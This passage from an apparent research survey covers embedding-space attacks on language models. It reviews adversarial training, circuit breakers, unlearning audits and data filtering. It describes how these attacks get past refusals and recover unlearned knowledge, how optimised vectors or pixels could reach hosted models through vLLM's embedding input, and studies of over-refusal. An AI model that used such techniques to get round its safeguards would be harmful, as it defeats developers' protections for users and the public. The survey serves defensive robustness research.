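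The attack must be weak enough to fail fairly often at every size. This is hard to achieve by limiting distance, so the researchers could instead limit how many numbers the attacker can change in each embedding, as in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. This would also directly test Fort's theory, in which an attacker's power depends on how many numbers they control, not on what fraction of the vector these make up. An attacker who controls 112 numbers per embedding should do equally well at widths of 1,024 and 3,584, if χ is the same. One who controls a thirty-second of each embedding gets 32 numbers in the narrower model and 112 in the wider one, and should do better against the wider one. If success didn't follow this pattern, something other than capacity would have to explain any effect of size.

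Recording the success rate after every step would show both how often the attack works within a fixed number of steps and how much computation it needs to reach a given rate, such as 50%. Repeating the test with random embedding changes of the same size would show whether the gradient helps more on larger models. Reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one would take nearly 400 requests per model, about four times as many as most of these studies used. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B would be a useful pair to add because they differ in width but both have 36 layers.

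## Tests of models trained to resist

Developers can also use embedding attacks to train models to resist attacks. This training has cut the success rates of some text attacks from above 70% to below 10%, but it often makes the model's answers less useful. It offers much less protection against someone who has the weights. When Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models they had trained this way, an unconstrained embedding attack still broke every one.

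### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training sets two searches against each other. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used for images, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over x of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

Here x is an input and δ is a change within the permitted budget. The inner search finds the most damaging change, and the outer one adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it.

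An attacker of an image classifier may want any wrong label, but an attacker of a chat model wants a particular harmful reply. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore use PGD to find the shift in a request's embeddings that makes this reply most probable. In their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), they then update the weights to lower

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

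The first term makes a refusal more probable under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less probable. The third term keeps the model useful, because without it a model can learn to refuse everything.

The second term needs a limit. Cutting the harmful reply's probability from one in a million to one in a billion makes no practical difference, but it lowers the loss by 6.9, as much as cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained too hard on this term stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers nearly switch the term off once it falls below a cutoff.

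A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It measures h, the amount by which the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful reply compared with the original model, on a logarithmic scale. It then penalises (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant. With β at 0.25 the target is h = 2, which multiplies the odds in favour of refusing by about 7.4. Overshooting also raises the loss, so the model has less reason to drift far from its original behaviour. (The formula as printed has a minus sign that would reward missing the target, presumably a misprint.)

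CAT and CAPO take far less computation than training on text attacks. R2D2, an earlier method, trains a model against GCG, which runs the model on 512 candidate texts at every step. Five GCG steps take 2,570 forward and backward passes for each attacked example, while ten PGD steps take 20. Over all of training, R2D2 used about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT, partly because it made more updates to the weights.

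### Gains and costs

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests with text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. They also sent 40 harmless requests and had the models' general answers scored out of ten on MT-Bench:

| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
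| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

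The models' resistance came from the attacks in the training loop. When the researchers ran CAPO's fine-tuning without those attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40.

A model can have a low attack success rate because it refuses requests based on their phrasing instead of their content. The R2D2 model resisted GCG on all 40 harmful requests but answered only 42.5% of the harmless ones. It refused a command to tell a story but complied when asked "Could you please". The same polite wording also got it to answer a harmful request. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this pattern in their own models too, and attribute it to training data in which nearly all the harmful requests are commands.

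Multiple-choice exams tend to miss this damage, because researchers usually run them without the formatting that marks a chat. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. CAT lowered this win rate on all six models they tested, sometimes drastically. Their own variant, ER-CAT, did better on some models and worse on others:

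| Model | GCG success: original, CAT, ER-CAT | Win rate: original, CAT, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85%, 13%, 16% | 77%, 37%, 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 75%, 7%, 8% | 91%, 16%, 29% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41%, 24%, 16% | 87%, 68%, 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11%, 3%, 2% | 86%, 46%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71%, 21%, 17% | 91%, 77%, 74% |
| Gemma-2B | 42%, 18%, 16% | 64%, 42%, 40% |

After the resistance training, the Mistral model usually lost to the older model it had nearly always beaten before. Few developers would accept this in exchange for resistance to GCG.

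In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) try to get more protection from the same attacks by weighting each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so that the examples the model handles worst count most. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, a τ of 1 gives the harder one 88% of the weight, while a τ of 10 gives it 55%. The method adjusts τ during training. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average success rate of four kinds of text attack from 44% to 21% when added to CAPO, and from 10% to about 6% when added to CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut the rate to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests.

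### Why training on vectors helps against text

It isn't obvious that this training should work against text attacks, because the attacks used in training move each embedding only a short distance. GCG adds a suffix of new tokens, so its prompts lie outside the region the model trained on. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

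Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation based on a much simpler model, a linear transformer that reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker may shift M of the examples by a distance of up to ρ before the model embeds them. If the model trained against shifts of up to ε in its embeddings, its expected error under attack is at most

C · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + constant

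The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and C is a constant. A larger ε lowers the bound. For example, with two singular values, both equal to 1, the fraction is 2 when ε is 0, 1 when ε is 1, and 0.12 when ε is 2. Training against changes to the embeddings can therefore protect against changes to the input.

The result is only suggestive for chat models. It gives an upper bound on the error, not its actual size, and the bound includes a constant that remains however large ε becomes. Training determines the singular values, so they may change with ε. The proof also assumes an attacker who makes small changes to continuous inputs, while a text attacker swaps whole tokens.

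Fu and Wang's experiments are also inconclusive. ER-CAT adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values, because the bound is lower when none of them is very large or very small. But Fu and Wang also gave the safety terms a fifth of the weight they have in CAT, which could by itself explain why Vicuna stayed more useful. Changing the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect.

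A developer with enough computing power can also train a model on text attacks directly, but training on weak attacks gives little protection. Meta-SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, trains a model to ignore fixed, simple examples of hidden instructions. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest recent attacks still succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time.

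Chen and colleagues got better results by training on strong text attacks, using the best of 240 candidates for each example. On one benchmark, attackers given 800 tries per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the team's version of Qwen3.6-27B and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Part of the gain came from a new training loss, which compares the model's behaviour under attack with the undefended model's behaviour on the clean text. The usual loss compares it with the undefended model's behaviour under the same attack, which keeps the new model close to insecure behaviour. CAPO made a similar choice in 2024 because training was unstable when the reference model was also under attack.

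### Training in later layers

The developer can also attack deeper layers of the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used PGD on the embeddings and on the activations at four later layers, with a separate distance limit at each. They hoped this would remove more of the processing behind harmful answers, since later layers represent more abstract features of a text.

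On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 0.9% of the time after their training, compared with 3.9% after refusal training without attacks and 19.7% on the original model. The success rate of prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening of the reply, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on a general knowledge exam dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still get past its refusals with prompts they wrote by hand. None of their six automated tests attacked the embeddings or activations, so the results don't show whether the training protects against the kind of attack used in it.

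Gu and colleagues tested their defence inside the model. They collected 4,862 cases in which random noise at one layer had turned a safe reply into a harmful one. They fine-tuned each model for 20 steps to give its original safe reply while similar noise disturbed the vulnerable layers. They then blended the new weights with the old ones, choosing a mix that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within five points of the original model's.

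The benefit of training varied by model. At the most vulnerable layer, noise succeeded on 60% of the test cases for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before training and 28% after. The rate fell from 36% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These three models' accuracy on school maths problems dropped by one to four points. Gu and colleagues don't report how the trained models fare against their gradient attack, which was much stronger than noise at the best layer before training.

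### Circuit breakers

Training a model to refuse leaves its harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself. They run harmful text through the original model and through the copy they are training, and compare the activations at chosen layers with this loss:

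max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new activations)

One loss is highest when the model's activations on harmful text point in the same direction as they did before training. If the original activation is (3, 4), an identical new one gives a loss of 1, while (4, −3), which is at right angles to it, gives 0. Training therefore turns these activations towards an unrelated direction, and an answer that begins harmfully tends to turn into nonsense or a refusal. A second loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. The training requires examples of harmful text but no attacks.

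On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reportedly reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%, prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, and the embedding attack's from 80.4% to 9.6%, with almost no change in the model's general ability. Against Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other methods, the embedding attack succeeded 7.9% of the time, and every other attack tested had a success rate of zero.

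The reported success rates for the embedding attack were too low. In 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler pointed out that an attack with no limit on how much it can change the embeddings should nearly always succeed, as such attacks do in other fields. A rate near 10% therefore suggested a weak attack rather than a strong defence. After a few simple changes, their embedding attack succeeded on 100% of requests to the circuit-breaker models.

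Embedding attacks are a realistic threat to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them. This includes the circuit-breaker models, whose weights the developers released. Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack an "unrealistically strong threat model". Judging the defence only against text attacks is fair for a model that people reach through a chat window, and the re-evaluation doesn't undo the gains against those attacks. But their paper also presents embedding attacks as a stand-in for the worst case and lists robustness to them among its results.

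Some of the improvement on text attacks may reflect a lower threshold for refusing, since a model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more attacks. Confirm Labs, a research group, found in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024) that the share of harmless requests the Llama model refused rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound harmful but aren't. Zou and colleagues had measured a smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on ordinary conversations. In the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the testers reported that the model refused to help someone who had Covid and could barely breathe, apparently because the request included the phrase "without breaking the law". Participants also cited a report that someone had broken Cygnet within three hours of its release.

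### Voting over noisy copies

Random noise in the embeddings can break a model's refusals, as Dubey and colleagues showed, but it can also disrupt an attack. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) make ten copies of a prompt's embeddings and add different noise to each. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and the most common prediction is used. After 20 tokens, the model continues normally from the prompt without added noise, since a reply that begins with a refusal usually remains a refusal.

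This defence differs from the noise attack by taking a majority vote. If each noisy copy has a 20% chance of starting a harmful reply, independently of the others, at least one of ten will do so 89% of the time, but a majority will do so only 0.6% of the time.

On Vicuna-13B, the defence cut the success rate of GCG prompts from 94% to 2%, and of PAIR prompts from 84% to 30%. At this noise level, the model followed all the instructions in 27.5% of test prompts, down from 47%. The attack prompts came from an existing collection, so nobody had optimised them against the noise. The defence runs outside the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

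### Embedding attacks as a test

Because embedding attacks are fast, developers could use them to estimate how well a model will resist slower attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 open-weight models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They ran six text attacks on each model, with 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. They checked how well three quick tests predicted the result: sending the plain request, prefilling, and an embedding attack.

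The plain request was best at ranking models from different families, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. But the success rate of plain requests poorly reflected the size of the differences between models, because it was below 5% for all but the weakest. Suppose four models answer 0%, 1%, 3% and 40% of plain requests, and text attacks on them succeed 20%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the time. The two rankings match exactly, but the linear correlation is only 0.68.

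Embedding attacks gave a better linear fit, and the linear correlation of 0.87 in the paper's abstract almost certainly refers to them. They also ranked models better than plain requests did when the test used fewer than 50 requests, because a robust model may answer none of the plain requests in such a small test. The six text attacks took 1,731 seconds per request, compared with about five for the embedding attack and about one for the plain request.

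These correlations come from a varied group of existing models. A developer who trained a model against one of the quick tests could improve its score without making it equally resistant to other attacks. The study also predicts the success of text attacks, so a good score doesn't mean the model would withstand a long attack on its embeddings.

How much a passed test shows depends partly on how many requests it includes. Several of the results above come from tests with only 40 requests. An attack that works on 7% of requests would have about a 1 in 18 chance of recording no successes in a test of that size. With 300 requests, an attack that works on about 1% would have the same chance.

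A larger sample doesn't help if the search is weak, as the first tests of circuit breakers showed. A developer can check for a weak search by raising the attack's budget step by step. If the attack still fails when the budget is unlimited, the attack itself is probably at fault. As expected, the models trained by Xhonneux and colleagues resisted better than the originals within the training budget, but the attack succeeded against them when the budget was unlimited. The tester also has to judge the whole reply, because a circuit breaker may still turn the rest of the answer into nonsense after the model produces the affirmative target.

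Even a sound test covers only the kinds of access it gives the attacker. A model that passes a test limited to small changes in the embeddings may still be vulnerable to larger changes, attacks on later layers or fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights can use all of these methods.

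## Tests of models made to forget

Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, so some developers try to remove it or keep the model from learning it. Embedding attacks have recovered facts that unlearning was supposed to remove. But an optimised vector can also make a model output something it never learned, so a recovered fact isn't always evidence that the unlearning failed.

### Refusing and not knowing

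Suppose two models both fail to give someone's home address. One has memorised it but learned to decline, while the other was never trained on it. They look the same in a chat window. An attacker with the weights can push the first model back towards answering and make it reveal the address. The same attack on the second model produces at best an agreeable opening and a guess at the address.

Hossain and colleagues call the second kind of safeguard ignorance-based. They tested mainly the first kind, and on each of their 21 models at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. Two attacks that need no fine-tuning, prefilling and removal of the refusal direction, raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 97%. The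 paper concludes that making open-weight models robustly safe probably requires removing the harmful knowledge.

A model that lacks certain facts can't help an attacker who also lacks them, but an attacker who already has them can put them in the prompt or train the model on them.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Unlearning starts from a trained model and divides the data into a forget set and a retain set. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a text. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set:

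new θ = θ + η · gradient of L_forget

Here θ is the weights, η is the step size and L_forget is the loss on the forget set. This loss has no upper limit, so training for too long can ruin the model's other abilities.

Gradient difference tries to prevent this by minimising

L_retain − L_forget

which penalises the model for getting worse on the retain set. The protection is imperfect. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that gradient difference cut a Llama-3 model's conversation score from 7.8 out of ten to 1.3.

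Both methods make the answer less probable in the training contexts. Neither checks whether the weights still contain the fact, so a model can do well on the training objective just by no longer giving the answer when asked in the usual way.

### Questions about Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. They used 55 questions with short answers and checked each reply for a keyword. GPT-4 wrote the questions, along with affirmative openings that didn't give away the answers. One opening might be "Sure, Harry Potter's best friends are". The attack optimised vectors to make the opening probable.

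As in their tests on harmful requests, they measured cumulative success, counting a question as answered if any of 20 replies contained the right answer. Here, they collected the replies over 100 steps. They justify this measure by arguing that a model shouldn't reveal sensitive information even after repeated attempts.

They also looked for answers in the model's earlier layers, where a fact might still be present if unlearning had suppressed it only near the end of the computation. They applied the output step, which normally follows only the last layer, to earlier layers too and recorded the highest-scoring token from each. The text still continued from the last layer's token.

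| Model and test | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-2, asked directly | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked directly | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, separate vector for each question, last layer | 20.0% |
| Unlearned model, one universal vector, last layer | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, one universal vector, all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples, no vectors | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, vectors and random sampling | 38.2% |

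Reading all the layers added only three questions to the universal attack's total, and Schwinn and colleagues report that the first 16 layers contributed nothing. Two older methods that read intermediate layers without optimised vectors reached 7.2% and 9.0%. Using 20 vectors instead of one lowered the universal attack's rate from 30.9% to 25.5%, probably because of the same overfitting seen in the team's attacks on refusals.

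The attack scored 30.9% with multiple tries per question, while the original model scored 34.5% with only one. Given as many tries, the original model might have answered far more, so the attack may have recovered a smaller share of the lost knowledge than these figures suggest.

The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues taught Llama-2 the answers, then made it forget 1% of them by gradient ascent or gradient difference. The attack's target response was always "Sure, the answer is". They scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer. The attack raised the score from 0.28 to between 0.49 and 0.53 after gradient ascent, and from 0.26 to between 0.51 and 0.54 after gradient difference.

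Word overlap with the correct answer is weak evidence that an attack has recovered a fact. If the correct answer is "The author was born in Kuwait City", the reply "The author was born in Lima" contains five of its seven words. An attack could therefore raise the score just by making the model answer in full sentences.

### Repeated sampling

Random sampling without any vectors answered 27.8% of the Harry Potter questions, slightly more than the universal attack did using only the last layer. Sampling had 100 tries per question, compared with 20 for the attack, and Schwinn and colleagues had tuned the sampling temperature. Even so, the result suggests that unlearning had often made the right answer less likely without making it rare.

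Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested this on several unlearning methods and three benchmarks. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. When replies are simply right or wrong, they draw n replies, count the c that reveal the answer, and estimate the chance that k replies include at least one of these:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. If 2 of 200 replies reveal the answer, a random 64 of them have a 54% chance of including at least one that does. The measure rose sharply with k for nearly every method, including those that seemed to work when the model always output its most probable token.

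Some of these leaks may be guesses. When asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, a model retrained without the forget set still gave the correct number, 669, in one of 64 samples. An unlearned model's leak rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for a model that never saw the material.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a defence that samples replies during unlearning and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, it reduced leakage to almost zero over 128 samples. A defence that works against sampling may not work against optimised vectors.

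### When the vector carries the answer

Kuratov and colleagues showed that one input vector can make a model reproduce more than 1,500 tokens. An attacker who optimises a vector towards a complete answer may therefore be encoding the answer in the vector rather than extracting it from the model.

Chen, Xu and colleagues showed this on TOFU in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the full answer as the target and counted how many vectors the attack needed to produce it. On Llama-2, the attack needed an average of 3.07 vectors if the model had never seen the invented authors, 2.95 if it had learned about them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single vector could also make the model output 150 random characters, more than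 any text in the benchmark contains.

This kind of test can't distinguish forgotten facts from remembered ones. It should become less informative as models grow, because wider vectors can usually encode more text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, cites the result as evidence that embedding attacks aren't a reliable way to audit unlearning.

That conclusion is too broad. A vector's capacity limits how much text it could carry, but optimisation can only put the answer into the vector if the target provides information about it. Schwinn and colleagues optimise towards "Sure, the answer is", which provides no information about what follows. The objection is decisive when the target contains the answer, but much weaker against their design.

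In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend the objection to attacks that use the same text for every question. In one earlier attack, a model given a 100-token prefix answered about 55% of roughly 1,300 multiple-choice questions correctly. They calculate that the prefix holds about 1,500 bits and that encoding those correct answers takes about 1,430, so the prefix could in principle contain them. But its makers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which couldn't have supplied the answers to all the others.

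Feng and colleagues therefore tried to plant answers in a prefix. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions, used seven of those questions to optimise a prefix on the copy, and then gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers over, but it could also have helped the original model use knowledge it already had.

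Their most worrying result is that fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors improved its accuracy on questions about others. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it can't have learned about these authors before the experiment. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so testing on questions kept out of the optimisation doesn't fully rule out a false recovery.

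A convincing test needs four controls:

- The target contains no part of the answer.
- The attacker tests the vectors on questions not used to optimise them.
- A model that never saw the facts undergoes the same attack with the same number of tries.
- The original model, before unlearning, undergoes it too.

If, under attack, the model that never saw the facts answers 15% of the questions correctly, the unlearned model 45% and the original model 60%, then the attack has recovered 30 of a possible 45 percentage points, or two thirds of the knowledge.

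Schwinn and colleagues met the first two conditions. They optimised a universal vector on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions. With that vector, the model answered 28.6% of the remaining questions, close to the 30.9% it answered of those used in the optimisation. They don't report the other two controls. The third would have been easy to run on TOFU, because the ordinary Llama-2 had not been trained on text about the invented authors.

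The missing controls matter even more for their test on ordinary training data. They optimised a vector on 527 pairs of neighbouring sentences from the first Harry Potter book, and it raised Llama-3-8B's ROUGE-1 score for continuing 100 other sentences from 0.11 to 0.22. The vector might have drawn out memorised text or picked up the book's names and style from the 527 pairs.

Feng and colleagues recommend tests that put as little information as possible into the model. One such test is to search for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a given text, then divide the text's length by the prompt's. Producing 40 tokens from a 10-token prompt gives a ratio of 4. A high ratio is harder to explain as a planted answer, since a short prompt has little room for one.

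### Tampering attacks as an evaluation

Che and colleagues ran the largest comparison of attacks on unlearned models. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget biology knowledge relevant to weapons, saved models at several stages of training, and ran 11 attacks on 65 of them. Five of the attacks used text, and six changed the activations or weights. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

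To avoid planting answers, they optimised each vector attack to work on any question. The embedding attack shifted the vectors of a fixed introductory sentence within a distance limit, and a similar attack changed its activations at layer 5. The attackers optimised on 64 questions kept out of the test. Results for the original model and five of the methods were:

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
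|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text in a random direction. ELM trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, and TAR trains the model to resist simulated fine-tuning. TAR resisted attack best, but the conversation score of the model trained with it fell to 1.2 out of 10.

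Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. The embedding and layer-5 attacks were more useful as predictors, because models vulnerable to them also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks. These correlations were weaker for a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. The 65 models came from only a few training runs, so they provide less independent evidence than 65 separately trained models would.

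Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, so it raises the same problem as a planted answer. But Che and colleagues found that a single training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little training could hardly have taught the models the missing facts. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides an even better control, since fine-tuning unlearned models on biology texts also restored their knowledge of cybersecurity, which such texts don't teach.

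Multiple-choice scores can still overstate how much knowledge an attack recovers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. An attack that raises accuracy from 25% to 45% may therefore have restored only the model's ability to guess well. Guessing by length alone can't explain scores of 66% or 71%.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) looks for remaining knowledge without an attack. It compares a model's activations for a question about Harry Potter with those for a version that leaves out the identifying names. If the model knows the subject, the differences should point in similar directions across questions. In all ten models tested, the differences were more consistent for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of knowledge,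 because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world while TOFU covers many separate authors.

They also applied five unlearning methods to three models. Models with more scattered differences tended to reveal less when given examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. Under other attacks, such models could reveal more. The measure can't yet replace an attack, because its ranking of the models would depend on which attack concerned the developer.

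### Models that never learned

Filtering the training data avoids having to find and remove knowledge afterwards. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it, "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated". O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents about dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

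They attacked these models with universal vectors at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30, optimised on 32 separate questions with no distance limit. They scored the results with two tests, the first of which was multiple-choice and gave the model all the answers together. O'Brien and colleagues had left out questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone. In the second test, the researchers presented each answer separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it.

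The attacks were "surprisingly effective" on multiple choice but failed in the second test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for choosing among options from the vectors. This would explain the failure in the second test, which had no options, though they didn't test this explanation directly. On multiple choice, circuit breakers combined with training against activation attacks resisted better than filtering did, but filtering did better in the second test. Combining filtering with these defenses gave more protection against activation attacks than either approach did alone.

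The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as earlier defences had survived. But they could answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the facts. Circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no model withstood an attack that combined the passage with fine-tuning.

Filtering may have a growing advantage over unlearning as models get larger. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the knowledge after individual tokens had been filtered from the training data as after RMU. Filtering whole documents raised the number only 1.5 times relative to RMU. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover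 the knowledge, relative to the computation used to train them, but this weakness grew faster with RMU than with filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent. They trained models on filtered data and regularly inserted steps that made medical text less probable. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to fine-tune the model to the level of an unfiltered one. Unlike fine-tuning, an embedding attack can't train the missing knowledge into the weights, so it would have to find knowledge that the filter had missed or supply the facts itself.

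## Open-weight models in use

Someone who wants an open-weight model that doesn't refuse rarely needs to attack its embeddings, because people have already published thousands of modified copies. Embedding attacks matter more when a user can send vectors to a model that someone else runs, or when a developer has built a model to resist other kinds of tampering. The damage an attack can do depends on the model's abilities, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

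### Who can supply the vectors

Anyone who runs a model themselves can change any vector in it. Users of someone else's system can normally send only text, but some serving programs, which run a model and answer requests from other computers, also accept embeddings.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, accepts embeddings as input. According to its *Prompt Embedding Inputs* documentation, the sender supplies one embedding vector per token. In a chat, these vectors can go before or after ordinary text in any message, including the system message, which normally holds the owner's instructions. An attacker could therefore optimise vectors on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model and send them to a server that runs the same model.

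The option is off by default, and vLLM's developers tell operators to enable it only for trusted users. They warn that vectors of the wrong shape can cause crashes, but their warning does not concern refusals. GitLab's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) notes that the developers responded to a security flaw by switching the option off but did not fix the underlying cause, so a sender can still disrupt a server that has it on.

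Amazon and NVIDIA offer the same option in software built on vLLM. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends it when an image encoder or a retrieval system has already produced the vectors. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a setup in which an intermediate program turns users' text into embeddings and sends them to the model. Users still send only text, so an attacker would need control of the intermediate program.

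vLLM can also accept ready-made vectors for images, video and audio. An answer on its forum, *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*, gives the vision model Qwen2-VL as an example. In another thread, *Unable to pass precomputed image embeddings to vLLM*, a user had switched the option on for the newer Qwen3-VL but was struggling to make it work.

An attacker who can only upload a picture has less control than one who can set the embedding vectors directly, because the model's image encoder can't produce every possible vector. But with a downloaded copy of the model, the attacker can compute gradients back through the encoder to the pixels. Rounding to valid pixel values loses far less than rounding a vector to the nearest token, because neighbouring pixel values are close together. Pictures are therefore a more promising way than text to carry a gradient attack into a hosted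 model.

The retrieval route that Fort described exists only if the system inserts documents as vectors. If it inserts them as plain text, someone who plants a document can attack only through text.

Vectors can also get past a filter that reads only text prompts. An operator could convert each vector to its nearest token and screen the result. This would expose the requests in Li and colleagues' attack, because the nearest tokens to the shifted vectors still spelled out the original text. It would not help with freely optimised vectors, which have no readable equivalent, but the operator could still screen the model's answers.

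Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, showed that someone who distributes a model can also tamper with its embeddings at deployment, without changing its weights.

### Other ways to remove refusals

An embedding attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the attacker has to supply the vectors every time. An attacker who fine-tunes the model or removes its refusal direction only has to do so once, because they can save the modified weights. Anyone who loads those weights gets a model that rarely refuses.

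| Method | Lasting change to the model | Work for each new request | What others need to reuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack on one request | None | A new optimisation | The same request, model and vectors |
| Universal embedding attack | None | Adding the vectors | The same model and software that accepts vectors |
| Removing the refusal direction | Yes, if saved in the weights | None | The modified weights |
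| Fine-tuning | Yes | None | The modified or added weights |
| Downloading a modified copy | Already made | None | The download |

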